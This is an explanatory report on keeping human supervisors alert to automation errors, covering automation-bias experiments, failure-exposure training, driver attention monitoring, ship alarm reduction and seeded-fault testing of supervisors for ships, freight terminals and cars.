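If a driver ignores every warning, an automatic stop can leave the car standing in live traffic. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that most cars with this feature keep steering within the lane as they slow down, and some also call for help. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco caused the same problem on a larger scale. Operators can reduce the danger by choosing safe stopping places in advance.

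### Letting trainees see the automation fail

These limits can't cover every hazard, so many systems still need someone to notice mistakes. Simply warning people that a machine can be wrong does little. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI system. When the system was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who hadn't and 4% for people working without the system. The warning helped more in a second phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

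Letting people see an automated aid fail seems to work better than warning them that it might. In a 2008 study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

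Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports a companion experiment from the same year in which the aid missed faults instead. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. The aid announced faults, named their causes and suggested repairs. The experimenters warned all the students to check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter then told them how well they had detected the faults.

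The table shows how the 23 students who completed the experiment did in a later test lasting 100 minutes.

| Aid's failure in the test | Students who only got a warning | Students who also saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First fault it did not announce | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second fault it did not announce | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

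The training made a large difference at the first missed fault. By the second, the other students had seen a failure and had nearly caught up. But on a ship, the first missed fault may cause a grounding, so it is much better to experience one in a simulator.

The training did not help with the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, Bahner and colleagues report that seeing wrong diagnoses in the earlier experiment did not make people check more while the aid was silent. Trainees therefore need to experience each kind of failure. For example, a navigator who has practised spotting bad routes may still trust a depth alarm that someone has switched off.

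A larger experiment suggests that the benefit can last for two hours. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar aid. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference persisted throughout.

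Two hours is short compared with a career at sea. The coding study described earlier suggested that extra caution could fade after a single correct task, although that result came from very few people. Until someone measures the effect over months, companies should probably repeat the training regularly.

Training people to look also does not guarantee that they will take in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong. Four of those five seemed not to have properly registered what they saw.

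### Returning the task to the person

Supervisors may also monitor automation better if they occasionally do its task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three half-hour sessions with a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation monitored the engines, and participants detected few of its failures in the first 40 minutes.

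In one group, everyone then took over the engine task for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. Both groups caught significantly more failures afterwards. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often people on a longer watch would need such periods.

A person may do the task worse than the machine during those ten minutes, and each change of control could cause mode confusion like that on the Manawanui. Manual periods would therefore be safest in open water, with a second person confirming each change. An officer could also leave the autopilot on and plot the ship's position from radar ranges for ten minutes, which exercises the skill needed to catch a false GPS position.

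### Accountability and effort

Holding people accountable for their accuracy has had mixed results. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for their decisions, which would leave less room for improvement.

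Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots would probably both feel accountable and check more. A company that uses threats to make pilots feel accountable may get defensive paperwork instead.

Paying a bonus for accuracy also made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. It mattered little whether the AI's first few answers were all correct or all wrong, which seems to conflict with the Berlin results. One possible reason is that people learn from an early failure only if they recognise it, and the experimenters in the Berlin study of missed faults made sure that trainees did.

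The effort required mattered more than the bonus. When people had to type in the correct value after rejecting one of the AI's figures, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A terminal that makes planners write a long explanation for each rejected loading plan may also discourage rejections. It could instead let them reject a plan with one click and ask for the details later.

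### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A supervisor who decides first can't simply copy the machine. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in invented criminal cases. A supposed AI system advised them either before or after they made their own judgements. Wrong advice did more harm to their judgements when it came first.

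Deciding first can also make people discount good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), some radiologists recorded a provisional decision before seeing an AI's assessment. They took no longer than the others, but agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Deciding first is therefore most valuable when the person has good independent information and the machine makes enough serious mistakes to justify rejecting some of its correct advice.

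People may also dislike having to think first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the recommendation did, but people tended to like and trust the system less when the design improved their performance more. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought, so a company's most enthusiastic testers may overstate the benefit for everyone else.

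A ship's officer could apply the method by plotting a radar position before looking at the GPS. The terminal planner would need something to base his decision on, such as the customer's past weights. The method doesn't suit a driver in an emergency, who has no time to make one decision and then compare it with another.

Most of these experiments lasted hours or less. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and they valued being able to share examples with other tutors, but they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. A remote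 assistant or freight planner might have the same complaint if nobody tells her what happened after she intervened.

### Monitoring the supervisor

Many cars that steer for the driver also monitor the driver's attention. Some only sense whether the driver's hands are moving the wheel, while others use a camera to follow the eyes or head. Mueller and colleagues point out that none of these systems can detect what a driver is thinking. A camera could have caught the Tempe operator looking down, but it can't show whether a driver has understood what is in front of her.

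IIHS, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how drivers respond to the simpler method. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel by measuring turning force, not with the cabin camera. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added increasingly insistent sounds. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

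Drivers got 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough. These warnings were a nuisance and may have taught drivers that a small nudge of the wheel was enough.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that first warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings, because they had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. The fall in escalations alone could therefore be mistaken for greater attentiveness.

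Escalation still has some value because it stops long lapses from getting longer. But averages can hide the drivers who need it most. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A fleet manager would want to identify such a driver, and a general reminder to all 14 drivers would probably achieve little.

Drivers also have to accept being watched. Nearly nine in ten owners of Subarus with a camera system that detects distraction and drowsiness said they used it most or all of the time, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). Drivers may therefore tolerate cameras better than carmakers fear, but keeping the system on doesn't prove that it makes them more attentive.

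Another approach, used in some cars, is to let the driver make small steering adjustments within the lane without switching the automation off. Drivers of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These figures reflect stated intentions rather than observed behavior, and drivers who already like to steer may choose such cars.

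Evidence from crashes is much weaker than evidence from behaviour. In HLDI's study of Mazdas, adding an attention alert to other features brought no further benefit. The Truth About Cars' *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety* suggests that the alert may have sounded too rarely to affect claims, because it works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph. It may also fail on roads without clear lane markings. The result casts doubt on that particular alert but provides little evidence about a camera that can respond within seconds.

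IIHS and HLDI have also questioned whether partial automation prevents crashes. The cars they studied were five to 11 years old, and HLDI accepts that newer systems may work better, according to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*. If partial automation doesn't prevent crashes, good driver monitoring might only offset a risk that the automation created by making drivers less attentive. To test this, researchers would need crash rates for similar cars with different kinds of monitoring, and for the same cars driven by hand.

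### Repairing the sources of needless alarms

Crews monitoring ship machinery already get far too many alarms. To reduce them, Lloyd's Register analysed six months of alarms on a large cruise ship and worked with the crew on the ten most frequent. Within a week, repairs cut alarms by 21%, equivalent to 101,925 over six months. Information gathered on board then led to a further 27% reduction, or 121,600 alarms. Together, these reductions removed a little under half of the original total, consistent with the cut of almost 50% reported in Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. The same approach cut alarms by 32% in seven days on a second cruise ship.

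Most of this work was ordinary maintenance. Crews could often do it without the equipment's manufacturer, but they needed time and the support of senior managers. On one ship, a severe alarm problem was linked to high staff turnover in the engineering department, according to The Maritime Executive, so an owner might recover some of the cost of the work by keeping experienced engineers.

Repairs should come before changes to alarm settings. If a pump keeps overheating, raising the alarm's temperature limit will make the control room quieter while the pump gets worse. Lloyd's Register similarly warns that removing alarms or adjusting settings first could hide underlying problems.

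The results show that ships can quickly eliminate many unnecessary alarms, but they don't show whether crews then respond better to the remaining ones. Suppose one alarm in ten is worth acting on, and repairs remove half of all alarms without losing any useful ones. One in five will then be worth acting on, which is an improvement, but most alarms will still need no action. To find out whether the quieter system is safer, the owner would have to compare how often and how quickly engineers respond to important alarms before and after the repairs.

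### Should ships keep a human watchkeeper?

After reviewing recent collisions, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) saw a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age", according to Pinsent Masons' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. MAIB plans to explore the question in future investigations and has not proposed removing officers from the bridge.

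The experiments on attention suggest that having people watch the radar while a computer steers is a poor use of them, since a machine can scan all night without getting bored. But a machine lookout can also fail without detecting the failure, as Tesla's cameras apparently did in fog and glare. An officer can notice that the radar picture makes no sense, radio another ship or deal with a situation nobody programmed the system to recognise.

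Suppose a machine misses 2% of ships on a collision course and an officer working alone misses 10%. If the officer relaxes because she is relying on the machine, she might miss 50%. Even then, if her misses are independent of the machine's, together they miss only 1%, and removing her would double the number of missed ships. But if fog or rain hides the same ships from both, she may add almost nothing.

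The case for keeping a watchkeeper is therefore strongest when she has different evidence and something useful to do. For instance, she could reset the watch alarm by entering the range to a landmark instead of pressing a button. This would show that she was awake and also check the ship's position. It would take more effort, though, so an owner should test whether officers do it properly before relying on it.

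### Testing supervisors with seeded faults

A company can measure how well its supervisors work by planting known errors, called seeded faults, in the work they check. The terminal could give the planner a loading plan with a wrong weight and see whether he rejects it. If he catches a share *p* of such faults, and each result is independent, his chance of catching all *n* is *p* to the power of *n*.

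For a planner who catches exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A planner who catches 95% of faults has slightly less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 in a test, and a planner with a lower catch rate has an even smaller chance. A perfect score on 59 faults therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true catch rate above 95%. A perfect score on 58 falls just short. If the planner misses one of the 59, the result no longer supports that claim, because a planner who catches 95% would miss at most one about 20% of the time. It supports only a rate above about 92%.

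A test that allows no misses will also fail many good supervisors. The table shows three tests that give the same assurance and how often a supervisor who really catches 99% of faults would pass each.

| Seeded faults | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a 99% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The company has to fix the test's design before testing starts. If it begins with 59 faults and adds more only when a supervisor misses one, a poor supervisor gets extra chances to pass and the stated confidence no longer holds.

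The faults must also resemble those that occur in real work. Testing a planner with 59 wildly wrong weights reveals little about whether they would notice a container declared as 18 tonnes that weighs 24. Repeating the same error 59 times would not provide 59 independent tests, because someone who recognised the first would probably recognise the rest. A tester should vary the type of fault, its difficulty and the time of day, roughly in proportion to how often each combination occurs and causes harm.

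Averaging the results can hide a weak supervisor. If nine planners catch every fault and a tenth catches half, the team's average is 95%, but a faulty plan that reaches the tenth planner has an even chance of getting through. The company needs separate results for individuals and for difficult conditions such as night shifts, even though measuring these takes many more faults.

### Why tests can flatter, and how to run them safely

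People who know that a test is under way may check more carefully than usual. Seeding also makes faults more common, and in the earlier visual search experiments, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Suppose a planner normally sees one dangerous error in 10,000 plans, but the tester adds one to every 50. His test score may be much better than his performance on an ordinary night, because he expects errors during the test.

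Testers can reduce this problem by telling staff that occasional tests are part of the job without saying when they will happen. They can also spread the faults over several months and compare the results with real errors that surface later. Inserting faults less often makes the test more realistic but slower. At one a week, a test with 59 faults would take a planner more than a year.

Permanent testing can be useful in itself. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether she caught them. This gives her practice and feedback that real weapons are too rare to provide. If a freight company ran similar tests permanently, the higher catch rate would become its normal rate. If it stopped the tests, it couldn't safely assume that the rate would stay the same.

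The seeded fault must be harmless if the supervisor misses it. At the container terminal, the tester could put the wrong weight in a copy of the plan and use separate software to stop that copy from reaching the cranes. A robotaxi company could send its remote staff recorded requests and make sure their answers didn't reach any vehicle. The company should suspend these tests when real requests start to queue, because a recorded request could delay an ambulance.

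Tests in moving vehicles need more caution, since even a correct response to a fake hazard could be dangerous. A driver who brakes hard for a simulated pedestrian may cause a real collision behind her. Shipping companies can test the whole intervention in a simulator, where an officer must notice a false position, work out the ship's true one and turn away from a shoal. In open water on a real bridge, a briefed second officer could show him a recorded display and ask what he would do, but nobody should feed a false position to the autopilot or disable a working alarm.

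Staff also need a way to report a real emergency that nobody can mistake for a test. The tester should list every seeded fault and remove each one afterwards, so that no fake weight ends up in the next voyage's records.

### What to record in service

Companies should keep measuring supervisors' performance once the system is in use, since its software, staff and workload will change. Four figures cover most of what a supervisor can get right or wrong.

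| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Faults caught in time, divided by all known faults, with seeded and real ones counted separately | Leaving out faults that came to light only later |
| Time to act | Time from the first available sign of trouble until the override takes effect | Using an average that hides the slowest responses |
| Wrong overrides | Changes that made the result worse, divided by all changes that the company could assess | Treating every disagreement with the software as a mistake |
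| Alarms per hour | All audible alarms, with the busiest ten minutes and the share needing action | Relying on people's memory or on a daily average |

The company should record how often the override took effect too late, as well as how long it took, because the time taken is hard to judge without knowing how much time was available.

Wrong overrides are often the hardest errors to count. Where a mistake would lose only some time or money, a company can run a randomised trial like the car-parts retailer's. For dangerous decisions, it can replay the data in a simulator or ask experts who don't know the outcome to judge the decision. It has to count wrong overrides alongside the catch rate, because a planner who rejected every plan would catch every fault but also halt the terminal.

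Logs are usually better evidence than recollections. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared. Even attentive observers can miss a lot. During one cruise ship's departure, Lloyd's Register recorded 106 alarms, but its observers noticed only 42. Some alarms had sounded at the same time, and others had made no sound because a watchkeeper had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them.
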